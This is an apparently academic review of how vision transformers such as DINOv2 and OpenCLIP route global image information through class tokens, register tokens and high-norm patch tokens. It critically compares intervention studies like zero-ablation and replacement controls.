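The patch term could still contain class information that the classifier can't use, because the classifier wasn't trained on patch-only outputs. For example, a classifier that tells dogs from cats by the first entry of a vector will fail if the same difference is in the second entry instead. Rotations don't affect CKA, so the low CKA makes a simple rotation like this unlikely. But CKA gives most weight to the largest differences, so it could also be low if the patch term contains class information alongside larger differences of another sort, such as lighting or layout. A classifier trained on patch-only outputs would show whether the class information is missing or only in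 a different form, but Lappe and Giese don't report one.

The narrower finding is enough for many purposes. For example, it suggests that a classifier trained on image embeddings will probably fail in the two larger models when applied to what attention collects from the patches.

### One image with a cosine near zero

Lappe and Giese illustrate the problem with one image, for which the giant model with registers produces a clean attention map. They averaged the patch features using the map's weights and compared the result with the layer's total output. The cosine similarity was −0.0092, so the two vectors are almost at right angles. They add that not every image gives such an extreme result.

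In a space with more than a thousand dimensions, two unrelated vectors usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so −0.0092 is what one would expect from vectors that have nothing to do with each other. But the patch average is part of the total output. Write $r$ for everything else in that output. Then

$$\cos(p,\, p+r) = \frac{\lVert p\rVert^2 + p \cdot r}{\lVert p\rVert \, \lVert p+r\rVert}$$

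If $p$ and $r$ were at right angles, $p \cdot r$ would be zero and the cosine would be positive. For the cosine to be zero, $r$ must point slightly against $p$, enough to cancel it. For example, if $p$ = (0, 1) and $r$ = (4, −1), the output is (4, 0), which has no component along $p$.

The amount of cancelling required depends on the length of $p$. If the patch term is very short compared with the rest of the output, a very slight opposition is enough, and the result mainly shows that the patches contributed little. If the patch term is long, the rest of the output must be removing what the patches supplied, which would be much more surprising. The cosine is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the lengths too.

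For whole sets of images, Lappe and Giese give a similar argument. Put the full outputs for all images in a matrix $X$, and write it as $X_p + X_r$, the patch terms plus the register terms. The table of similarities between images then splits into four parts:

$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

The first part contains the similarities between the patch terms of different images. An attention map over the patches directly helps to explain only this part. If registers supply most of the output, most of the arrangement comes from the other three parts. A clean attention map may then show $X_p$ accurately but explain little about why the model places two images close together.

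### Which findings apply to the large model

The paper's title and abstract refer to "large ViTs" in general, but its findings hold down to different model sizes.

| Measurement | Small and base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers: length of terms | Patch and skip terms both contribute | Both contribute | Skip term dominates |
| No registers: class token before the last layer | Far from final | Far from final | Nearly final |
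| No registers: CKA of patch-only output | No evidence of a disconnect | Unclear | Disconnected |
| Registers: attention in the last layer | Mainly on patches | Larger share on registers | Larger share on registers, varies widely |
| Registers: CKA of patch-only output | Nearly perfect | Lower | Low, register-only output closer |
| Registers: classifier applied to patch-only output | Better | Poor | Poor |

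Only the giant model completes the class token early, with the skip connection dominating the output. The large model is the smallest that relies on registers. This study gives users of DINOv2 Base, a very common choice, no reason to doubt that the last layer draws its summary from the patches.

The original giant model differs from the three models distilled from it in both size and training method, and the large model also helps to separate these two factors. The shift towards registers already appears between base and large. If Meta built the register versions in the same way as the originals, base and large share a training method, so size is the more likely cause of the shift. The evidence that size matters is therefore better for the register effect than for the skip connection effect.

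### The overparameterisation hypothesis

Lappe and Giese suggest that the larger models are overparameterised, meaning they have more capacity than the training task requires. They build on two findings about classifiers. First, large networks tend to learn very simple representations in the last layer. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, all images of a class are mapped to nearly the same point. Second, in overparameterised classifiers, a linear map can already separate the classes before the last layer, so the final layers contribute little to separating them.

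In DINOv2, this would mean that a large enough model solves its image-level task early and stores the answer in a few tokens, which the last layer then reads. Without registers, the model can store the answer in high-norm patch tokens or in the class token, which is present from the first layer and passes its state along the skip connection. With registers, the model stores it there instead. On this view, registers clean up the patch tokens but don't change the model's behaviour, because it still finishes its summary early and reads it from somewhere other than the final patches.

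Lappe and Giese's hypothesis is attractive because it explains high-norm tokens, reliance on registers and early completion of the class token with a single cause, and it fits the trend with model size. But they don't test its central step, since they don't measure how simple the last-layer representations of the four models are, or at which layer classes become separable. The findings about neural collapse also come from networks trained on class labels. DINOv2's image-level loss compares distributions over learned categories, which is similar enough to make the analogy reasonable, but DINOv2 is also trained with a patch loss, which classifiers don't have.

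Bach et al. found high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small, so parameter count alone can't predict which models are affected. The hypothesis could still be right, because overparameterisation is relative to the task, and a small network may have spare capacity if it only has to learn 1,000 labels. But testing it requires an independent measure of spare capacity. Otherwise, one could decide whether a model is overparameterised by checking whether it shows the effect, and no result would count against the hypothesis.

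Depth is a simpler explanation, though it can't be the whole one either. The class token is a running sum over blocks, and each part of a longer sum tends to be a smaller share of it. If every block added an equal update in the same direction, the last one would supply 8% of the sum in a 12-block model and 4% in a 24-block model. The giant model is deeper still, so its last layer should matter less. But the large model has twice as many blocks as the base model, and its class token still jumps at the last layer.

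The giant model's last layer may change the class token little because late layers in networks with skip connections generally do little. *Cutting the Skip* (2025), a paper on training transformers without these connections, describes earlier findings that many of the deeper layers in modern transformers contribute very little after training and can be removed with minimal loss. This would explain the result without a special account of where the model stores global information. Lappe and Giese tracked only the class token, but one could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the giant model's patch tokens also pass through the last layers almost unchanged. If they do, the late layers do little in general, whereas if they keep changing while the class token stays the same, the class token has reached its final form early.

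The general account doesn't fit every DINOv2 result. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that DINOv2's accuracy fell rapidly when they removed its last layers. This agrees with the late jump in the three smaller models, but it would be surprising in a network whose last layers do almost nothing.

### From the last layer to the whole network

The image embedding can depend on the patches even when it is decoupled from them in the last layer. In the giant model without registers, the class token took in information from the patches in earlier blocks.

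How much this matters for the final patch features depends on how much the patch tokens change afterwards. Suppose the class token collects most of its information about a dog ten blocks before the end. Patch tokens have skip connections too, so the token for the patch over the dog's head may reach the output almost unchanged. The final patch features would then still be a good guide to what went into the embedding, even though the last layer's patch term is negligible. If the patch tokens change a lot over those ten blocks, the class token used features that are no longer present at the output. Lappe and Giese's measurements are compatible with both possibilities, because they compare the embedding with what the last layer extracts from the patch tokens, not with the tokens themselves. Applying the decomposition that Gandelsman and colleagues used on CLIP to the giant model would show at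 what depth its class token collects most of its information.

The study also covers a single family of models, DINOv2, and because of the distillation, the four sizes without registers aren't independent examples of how vision transformers behave. The results don't show whether a giant CLIP or supervised model would also finish its class token early. Much broader comparisons are feasible. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer et al., 2023) compared Base-size models trained with six methods, including full supervision, CLIP, DINO and MAE, and extended the analysis to 20 models with different architecture sizes and patch sizes.

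Lappe and Giese also didn't retrain any model, which limits what they can claim about causes. The NeurIPS version is titled *Register and [CLS] tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features*, with "induce" replacing the preprint's "yield", and its abstract clearly attributes the faulty behaviour to these tokens. The experiments establish that in the giant models the skip connection or the registers carry the information that the patch term lacks, but not that the patch term would match the embedding without these routes. A model without them might go back to storing its summary in high-norm patch tokens, as Lappe and Giese point out when they propose future models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. Showing that the tokens cause the decoupling would take at least two models of the same size and training, one with the route and one without it.

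Such a pair would also show whether decoupling is a defect. Lappe and Giese cite work on neural collapse that links simple last-layer representations to better accuracy and generalisation, so finishing its summary early may make a model better at image-level tasks. Forcing the last layer to draw on the patches could make the embedding easier to trace but somewhat worse for those tasks. Lappe and Giese call for comparing models of matched complexity to find out whether this trade-off exists.

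## Do patch features depend on the class token?

Patch tokens can attend to the class token in every block, so information about the whole image may flow back into the local features. Overwriting the class token with zeros badly damages the patch features of DINOv2 models without registers, but nobody has shown whether those patches need the image information in the class token or only need a token with normal values. Researchers have tested this more fully with register tokens. In small and base models, registers with normal values are enough for the usual tasks, even if the values come from a different image.

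### The relay hypothesis

Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *FlowCut* that information travels between distant patches through the class token, even though attention lets any patch take information directly from any other. They studied the vision transformers inside vision-language models, where a language model receives the patch tokens, and wanted to know which of these tokens the language model could do without.

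Tong and colleagues recorded which token each token attended to most in each layer. In early layers, patches attended mainly to their neighbours and the class token, while the class token spread its attention widely. In deep layers, both the patches and the class token attended to the same small group of distant patches, which Tong and colleagues call hub tokens. They infer that the class token must have passed information about distant patches to each patch, because patches had little direct access to that information in the early layers. They take as further support that the average distance between a patch and the token it attended to most grew with depth.

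All of this evidence is correlational, because it comes from observing attention without blocking the route through the class token. The hub tokens may have keys that match almost any query, like the attention sinks that Lu and colleagues found in CLIP. Patches and the class token would then both attend to them without any relay. Recording only the most-attended token also leaves out the rest of each patch's attention. If a patch gives 10% of its attention to a neighbour and 0.5% to each of 180 distant patches, only the neighbour is recorded, even though 90% of the attention goes to distant patches.

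Attention to the class token may also transfer very little. Tong and colleagues found that some tokens with high attention scores have small value vectors, and they don't rule this out for the class token. Their pruning method removed 88.9% of the visual tokens from the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B and kept 96.0% of its average performance, compared with 94.4% for the best earlier method. This shows that their criteria, which include the class token's attention, pick out useful patches well, but that could be true even if the class token isn't a relay.

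Two experiments described earlier stopped patches from getting global information through the class token, and both give evidence against the idea that patches in classification models depend on it. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, patches were no harder to classify when they could not attend to the class token. The model in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* still classified most images correctly, although its class token had no information to pass to the patches before the last attention block. These experiments tested only whether the object's class could be recovered, so patches might still use the class token for other information, such as lighting or layout.

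### Zeroing the class token in DINO models

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) ran the broadest intervention study of self-supervised models, *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. They compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four, each in the Small and Base sizes. Their basic intervention was zero-ablation, which replaces a token's activations with zeros to see what depends on them. They did this after every block so the token could not recover its information from the patches and pass it on later.

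They then tested the features on four tasks:

- Classification used a linear probe on 50,000 ImageNet images, with 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- Retrieval checked whether two altered versions of the same photograph were nearest neighbours, using 2,000 photographs.
- Correspondence matched patches between two altered versions of the same photograph and counted a match as correct if it fell within one patch of the right place.
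- Segmentation used a linear probe on each patch token to predict object classes in Pascal VOC 2012.

Zeroing the class token reduced classification and retrieval to 0.1%, but this is true by construction, since both tasks read the token that the intervention has erased. The correspondence and segmentation scores are more informative because they read the patch tokens:

| Model | Correspondence, intact | Class token zeroed | Segmentation, intact | Class token zeroed |
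|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 72.0 | 56.1 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| DINOv2 Base | 72.9 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 46.1 |
| DINOv2 Small, registers | 69.1 | 68.3 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| DINOv2 Base, registers | 71.2 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| DINOv3 Small | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| DINOv3 Base | 77.1 | 79.5 | 83.4 | 82.8 |

Without registers, segmentation lost 37 points in the Small model and 26 in the Base model. With registers, no dense task lost as much as one point, and correspondence in DINOv3 Base improved. The pattern also held on 12,234 image pairs from SPair-71k, a benchmark that pairs real photographs of different objects from the same category. Matching accuracy fell from 38.5% to 15.6% in DINOv2 Small, but only from 35.7% to 35.2% in the version with registers.

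Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers make the dense features less dependent on the class token. Comparing DINOv2 with and without registers tests this claim better than comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3, because DINOv3 also differs in its patch size, position encoding and training.

In a blog post on the same experiments, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi describes the zeroing as happening only at the final layer. That can't have produced the dense results in the table, because patch tokens receive no information from other tokens after the last block, so zeroing another token's output at that point leaves them unchanged.

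### What a zero vector does to attention

A token set to zero stays in the network. In the next block, LayerNorm turns the zeros into its learned shift, so the token still has a key and a value. These are the same for every image and may be unlike any that occurred in training. The other tokens still attend to it, though perhaps much more or much less than usual.

Suppose a patch token attends to one register with a score of 3 and to three other patches with a score of 0 each. After the softmax, the register gets a weight of 0.87 and each patch 0.043. Suppose also that the register's value vector is zero, so it contributes nothing to the result. If zeroing the register changes its score from 3 to 0, all four tokens get a weight of 0.25, and the three patches contribute almost six times as much as before. The patch token changes drastically, even though the register contributed no information.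 Replacing the register with another vector that also scores 3 would have left the attention weights unchanged.

The class token in DINOv2 is an obvious candidate for this effect. Parodi reports that, without registers, it receives 20–36% of the patches' attention throughout the network. An abnormal class-token key can therefore disturb every patch in every block, even if the token holds nothing the patches need.

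### Registers with plausible values

Parodi and colleagues tested the registers with three replacement controls, which remove the image's own register content but, unlike zeroing, keep the activations in a normal range. The first used each register's mean activation at each layer, computed over 5,000 ImageNet images. The second used random noise with the same mean and variance as the real activations. The third used register activations from other images in the same batch, reshuffled at every layer.

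The results for the Small models were as follows. The cosine columns compare the patch tokens with those of the unmodified model.

| Registers | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv2 patch cosine | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation | DINOv3 patch cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.3 | 71.3 | 1.000 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 0.605 | 25.4 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
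| Mean | 67.0 | 71.6 | 0.959 | 62.1 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 0.955 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| Other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 0.952 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Setting the registers to zero hurts performance, especially in DINOv3, where classification falls by 36.6 points. But DINOv3 performs just as well with registers taken from unrelated photographs, so zeroing alone makes registers seem more necessary than they are. Correspondence showed the same pattern, as did the Base models, where every replacement stayed within about one point of the unmodified result.

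The attention maps support the explanation that zeros disturb the whole network. Parodi and colleagues compared the maps before and after each change using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they differ. In the last layer of DINOv3 Small, zeroing the registers gave a divergence of 0.177, while replacing them with their means gave 0.001. Under zeroing, the divergence started at 0 in the first layer and grew with depth, as expected if each disturbed layer passed abnormal inputs to the next.

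Zeroing four randomly chosen patch tokens lowered classification accuracy by at most 1 point in the Small models and 2.3 points in the Base models. Registers are therefore unusually sensitive to being zeroed.

Parodi and colleagues use the cosines to argue that the replacements alter the network's internal state, and that an ineffective intervention therefore doesn't explain the stable scores. The argument holds for DINOv2, where the cosines fall to about 0.95. In DINOv3 they are 0.998 or higher, so the patch tokens have hardly changed. A simpler reading for that model is that very little of the image-specific content in the registers reaches the patch tokens.

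One result seems to contradict these controls. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) studied the same Small version of DINOv2 with registers but intervened only at layer 8. Replacing one register with a mean had almost no effect on the similarity between the altered and original representations, but replacing a second reduced it to about 0.50. This would be odd, because Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers at every layer and still measured a patch cosine of 0.959. The two groups may have computed their means differently. A mean outside the registers' normal range would act much like zeros, and Parodi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.605 when they replaced the registers with zeros.

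The main experiment by Varma and colleagues has a related problem. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token as a combination of a few learned features, and then deleted features from the registers. Deleting the five most active features lowered similarity by 48.17%, and deleting the five least active lowered it by 47.05%. The autoencoder's reconstructions of register tokens have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals, so inserting a reconstruction may cause much of the drop even before any feature is deleted. Varma and colleagues also conclude that the failure doesn't depend on which features they remove and find that it looks the same for all images, which agrees with the replacement controls.

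### The missing control for the class token

The only evidence that patch features depend on the class token comes from experiments that replace the token with zeros. Parodi and colleagues show that zeroing greatly overstates how much the model depends on the content of registers, and the same may be true of the class token. They still list the buffering of dense features among their findings, based on the 37-point drop in segmentation from zeroing.

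Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its mean, but they report only the effect on classification accuracy, which was 0.1%, the same as with zeros. They take this to show that the class token, unlike the registers, holds image-specific content. It surely does, but the set-up would have produced this result in any case. They replaced the token after the last block as well, so every image ended up with the same embedding, and no classifier can do better than chance when all its inputs are identical. The registers had no equivalent test, because the classifier doesn't read them. The supplement, which gives the Base results and further controls, contains no correspondence or segmentation scores for a replaced class token either.

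Much of the loss may well come from the zeros themselves. Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's segmentation score by 30.9 points, about as much as zeroing the class token lowered DINOv2's, and using plausible values instead of zeros removed all of that loss in DINOv3. Zeroing the class token also does no damage once a model has registers, and those registers still work when their values come from a different image. So the patches in DINOv2 may have lost a normal target for their attention, which four registers can provide just as well.

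However, this argument has a gap. Parodi and colleagues replaced the registers and zeroed the class token in separate tests, leaving the other intact each time, so either could have supplied the patches with global information while the other was unavailable. Replacing both at once would show whether the patches in a register model need image-specific information from any of these extra tokens, but they don't report this test.

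A large loss of content is also less likely because class information appears late in the class token. In all three Small models, the accuracy of a linear probe on the class token stayed close to chance until about layer 8 and rose steeply only in the last few layers. For most of the network, the class token therefore had little readable class information to pass on. It may still have held other useful information, such as the general layout of the scene, and the last few layers may matter more than the rest.

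The patch tokens do lose something they had in common. Parodi and colleagues measured the effective rank of the patch tokens within an image, which is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where the $p_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between patches, scaled to sum to one. If the patches varied equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, the effective rank would be 10. Zeroing the class token in DINOv2 Small raised it from 13.5 to 18.1, so the patches became more varied. One explanation is that the class token normally adds a similar component to every patch. That component might describe the image, and a linear probe could then use it to label patches, since knowing that a photograph shows a railway helps to identify a blurred patch of train. But it might equally be the same for every image, and measurements within single images can't tell the two apart.

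The attention measurements also leave the question open. Zeroing the class token in the register models gave a divergence of only 0.026 in DINOv2 and 0.010 in DINOv3, and Parodi and colleagues infer that the class token mainly reads from the other tokens. But they report no such figure for DINOv2 without registers, the only one of the three models whose patch features got worse.

The controls already used for registers would resolve most of this. If segmentation in DINOv2 Small stayed near 70.8 with class tokens swapped in from other images, the patches would need only a normal token in that position. If it fell to around 33.7, they would need the class token from their own image. A result in between would show how much of the published loss comes from replacing the token with zeros.

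Inserting one image's class token into the processing of another image could provide more direct evidence. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines two methods for tracing information between tokens. Attention knockout sets selected attention weights to zero, which increases the remaining weights. It shows what goes wrong when a path is blocked, but not whether the model normally uses that path. Causal patching therefore inserts hidden states from another image and checks whether the answer shifts towards the one that image would produce. In a vision transformer, one could insert the class token of a beach photograph into the processing of a kitchen photograph. If the patch tokens over the kitchen floor became more like those for sand, the class token would be passing on image content and not just taking up weight in the softmax.

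### Do registers differ from one image to the next?

Parodi and colleagues show that several tasks don't need the image's own register content. A stronger claim, that the registers have no such content, grew out of work on high-norm patch tokens, whose role the registers took over. Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to show that these tokens hold global image information, but Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) concluded the opposite in *SINDER*.

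Wang and colleagues examined DINOv2's giant model without registers on 500 ImageNet images. High-norm tokens had an average norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for ordinary patch tokens. They also pointed in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between two of them within an image, compared with 72.8 degrees between patch tokens in general. Across images, the average angle between high-norm tokens was 5.5 degrees. The researchers concluded that these tokens contain essentially no local or global information about the input.

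Wang and colleagues base their explanation on repeated matrix multiplication. If a matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, five applications turn (1, 3) into (32, 0.09) and (2, −1) into (64, −0.03). Two very different vectors become long and almost parallel. The researchers approximated every block of the network as a matrix, multiplied the matrices together, and found the direction in which the product stretches vectors most, its leading left singular vector. From layer 20 onwards, this closely matched the direction of the real high-norm tokens, even though the calculation used only the network's weights and no images.

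This is strong evidence about the shared direction, but weaker evidence about what else the tokens contain. To make the calculation possible, Wang and colleagues assumed that the network processes a single token, which rules out any information arriving from other tokens. An angle of 5.5 degrees is also less negligible than it sounds for such long vectors. Two vectors of length 434 at that angle differ by

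$$2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75°) \approx 42$$

which is almost three quarters of the length of an ordinary patch token. There is plenty of room in this difference for information about the image.

Lappe and Giese found the same similarity in the registers of the giant model. The register with the largest norm, as it enters the last layer, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few extremely large entries dominate the vector and are nearly the same for every image. But the attention layer first applies LayerNorm, which in this model shrinks the outlying entries. It then computes keys and values with linear maps that can ignore those entries.

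LayerNorm's learned scale makes this possible, because dividing all entries by the same standard deviation doesn't change their proportions. In the earlier example, two vectors share one entry of 200 and have a thousand unrelated entries around 1 in size, so their cosine is about 0.98. If the learned scale multiplies the large entry by 0.01 and leaves the others alone, the large entry becomes 2 relative to the rest, and the cosine falls to about 0.004.

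Lappe and Giese use this to explain the earlier disagreement. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, which can ignore the shared entries, whereas Wang and colleagues compared whole vectors by angle, which the shared entries dominate. Registers can therefore carry image-specific information despite their high cosine similarity. Parodi's blog post gives evidence that they do, at least in the Small models. In DINOv2, linear probes on three of the four registers identified the ImageNet class of 61–64% of images, not far below the class token's 67.3%. One register in DINOv3 reached 50.1%.

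### Colour and appearance in the registers

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, looked for image-specific content by reconstructing images from frozen features of Base-size DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders. They trained one decoder on the patch tokens alone and another on the patch tokens and four registers. With DINOv2, the registers reduced the average squared pixel error on ImageNet by 3.28%. The patches evidently contain most of the information a decoder needs, but the registers add some that it can use.

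Much of this is overall colour. A linear probe on all the DINOv2 patch tokens explained 57% of the variation in an image's average colour, and adding the registers raised this to 66%. Shuffled registers and random noise gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the image's own registers and not from having extra inputs. Adding the registers made almost no difference for finer detail.

Drexlin and colleagues also changed the registers while keeping the decoder and the patch tokens fixed:

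| Registers given to the decoder | Error in average colour (× 0.001) | Remaining pixel error (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own | 0.57 | 12.77 |
| Predicted from the patches | 1.64 | 13.01 |
| Average over the training set | 4.51 | 13.54 |
| Predicted for another image | 6.25 | 13.87 |

With average registers, the colour error was about eight times as large, while the remaining error rose by only 6%. In another test, the decoder received the patches from an image and the registers from a colour-shifted copy of it. The average colour of the reconstruction shifted about half as far as the copy's had. Registers in these models therefore hold image-specific information, mainly about general appearance.

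The decoder had learned to use registers, so its errors when given the wrong ones don't show that only the registers contain the information. The second row suggests that the patches also contain much of it, because a separate network could predict useful registers from them.

These results are compatible with the replacement controls. Parodi and colleagues put the wrong registers into the encoder and tested whether the features could still be used to identify and match objects, which depends little on whether a photograph is slightly too warm or too dark. Drexlin and colleagues put the wrong registers into a decoder that had to reproduce the colours. They conclude that registers may be dispensable for classification but not in general. Parodi and colleagues likewise limit their claim to standard tasks on frozen features and leave open what happens under fine-tuning or in image generation.

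### Small models and the giant model

Parodi and colleagues found that register content is dispensable, but they tested only the Small and Base models. Lappe and Giese's results agree at those sizes, where the output computed from the patches alone matched the full attention output almost perfectly. Their finding that registers dominate the last attention step comes from the giant model.

The class token can also attend heavily to tokens whose image-specific content has no measurable effect on classification. Parodi and colleagues found that the class token in DINOv2 Base gives 25.6% of its last-layer attention to the registers, yet classification accuracy was 74.7% with registers from other images and 74.5% with the correct ones.

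The replacement controls could well give different results in the giant model. If its class token takes class information from the registers, replacing them with registers from other images should lower classification accuracy, and the size of the drop would show how much the image embedding depends on them. If accuracy stayed the same, the class information would most likely come through the skip connection, since the giant model without registers already has a nearly finished class token before the last layer. The patch features need a separate measurement, because the registers could be essential to the image embedding without having any image-specific effect on the patches.

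## Is the class token the only place where global information is stored?

In many vision transformers without registers, a few high-norm patch tokens also contain information about the whole image. In DINOv2's giant model, a linear probe can identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from one of these tokens 79% of the time, compared with 87% from the class token and 17% from an ordinary patch token. It is much less certain that the network uses these tokens as storage, because one CLIP-type model classifies images just as well when the same constant replaces them in every image.

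### A failure in object discovery

Researchers discovered high-norm tokens because DINOv2 did much worse than its predecessor, DINO, at finding objects without labels. LOST, an algorithm for this task, compares every pair of patches in an image, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, and adds similar patches until it can draw a box. The box correctly located an object in 61.9% of the Pascal VOC 2007 images with features from DINO, but in only 35.3% with features from a large DINOv2 model, even though DINOv2 does very well at segmentation and depth estimation.

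Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, looked for the cause in the norms of the patch tokens. In the giant model, most output tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but a small separate group had norms roughly ten times as large as the rest. About 2.37% of all patch tokens had norms above the cutoff of 150. These tokens separated from the others around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them.

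Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before any attention was applied, and found that high-norm tokens formed mainly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. These tokens were also more common near the borders of the image, where photographs tend to show less of interest. Image content doesn't fully determine their position. In the released DINOv2 model they also fell into vertical stripes, which the researchers traced to how the training code resized the position embeddings.

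### What the tokens contain

Linear probes showed that high-norm tokens had lost much of their local content. A probe correctly predicted a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. The error in reconstructing the patch's pixels was 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens.

For global content, Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either ordinary or high-norm, and trained a classifier on that token alone. These are some of the accuracies for the giant model:

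| Dataset | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft types | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Caltech-101 objects | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |

High-norm tokens give far higher accuracy than ordinary patch tokens on aircraft, cars and birds, but only about 3 points higher on ImageNet, where they stay 17 points below the class token. Ordinary patch tokens do surprisingly well on ImageNet, so a good deal of class information is spread over the whole image.

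Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to "store, process and retrieve" global information. The probes are evidence only that these tokens store global information.

Training with registers gave further evidence that high-norm patch tokens hold global information. It eliminated these tokens from DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised DeiT-III, and a single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. In a DINOv2 model without registers, high-norm tokens reached 73.3% on the aircraft test. In a model with one register, the register reached 71.1%, while the class token and the ordinary patches scored about the same as before, so the register had evidently taken over the high-norm tokens' role. Registers also raised LOST's score with DINOv2 from 35.3% to 55.4%.

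MAE models have no high-norm tokens, and Darcet and colleagues suspect this is because MAE's loss applies only to patches. In OpenCLIP, the high-norm tokens were clearly visible in the keys and queries but not in the values. The class token may therefore attend heavily to these tokens without receiving anything unusual from them.

### How to move a high-norm token

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to control high-norm tokens, which is needed to test what those tokens do. They recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP step in OpenCLIP Base, across 1,000 ImageNet images. This norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6, and the class token began attending strongly to single patches right after that.

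An MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to a token, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates there. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations on high-norm patches. In DINOv2 Large, the jump came at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and use them as follows:

1. Run a set of images through the model and mark every patch token whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
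2. Average each MLP neuron's activation over the marked positions, searching the layers up to a chosen depth (layer 5 for OpenCLIP, layer 17 for DINOv2). Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.
3. Add an extra token, filled with zeros, to the input.
4. While the model processes a new image, find each register neuron's highest activation over all tokens, write that value into the extra token, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

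The model's weights stay the same. The extra token, called a test-time register, takes on the high norm and receives the class token's attention, and the patches lose their outliers. Applying step 4 to an ordinary patch instead makes that patch a high-norm token. Random neurons had no such effect, even when Jiang and colleagues raised their activations to the level of the register neurons, so the direction that register neurons write matters as well as the strength.

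In DINOv2 Large, the edit worked about as well as retraining with registers:

| Task | Original | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| ADE20K segmentation, mIoU | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| LOST, VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

OpenCLIP hardly gained on LOST (30.8 to 30.9). Jiang and colleagues relate this to the values, which were already fairly clean.

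The method also gives causal evidence that a high-norm token loses its local content. Writing the name of one object on another fooled CLIP on 50.5% of test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the writing, the success rate dropped to 7.5%, about the same as the 7.6% from painting over the writing in the image itself. The network had effectively stopped using the local content of those patches, and no important amount of it had survived in other tokens.

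### Storage or a constant

The test-time register also holds global information. In DINOv2 Large, a probe on it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on the original high-norm tokens. A probe on the class token reached 85.6%, and one on a patch token from the centre of the image reached 73.3%.

This is a small problem for the storage account. The extra token starts as zeros, so apart from a few copied activations, all its information about the image must have come through attention. Any token with no local content of its own might collect a summary this way, whether or not later layers use it. A probe on an extra token without the copied activations would show how much of the 84.5% depends on the token having a high norm.

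Jiang and colleagues also tested whether OpenCLIP Base needs the content. They first set the register neurons to zero everywhere, so that no token became high-norm. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave every attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, which changes the head's output to

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i + a' v'$$

where $a'$ is the attention weight that $k'$ receives and all the weights together sum to one. For $k'$ and $v'$ they used the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%.

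The weight $a'$ can still vary with the image, but $v'$ can't, so the extra term contains no stored description of the scene. OpenCLIP Base needed an attention target and a fixed contribution from it. This agrees with the replacement controls for registers in small DINO models. It also suggests a simple reason why masking high-norm tokens together with their replacements damaged CLIP, since masking removes the target along with any content.

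But the result covers one model and one task, and high-norm tokens may not all work the same way. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attention sink. When a head has no update to make, it can attend to a token whose value is close to zero. Or it can attend to a token with a value of normal size, which adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. Only the second mechanism, which the paper calls broadcast, could pass on stored information.

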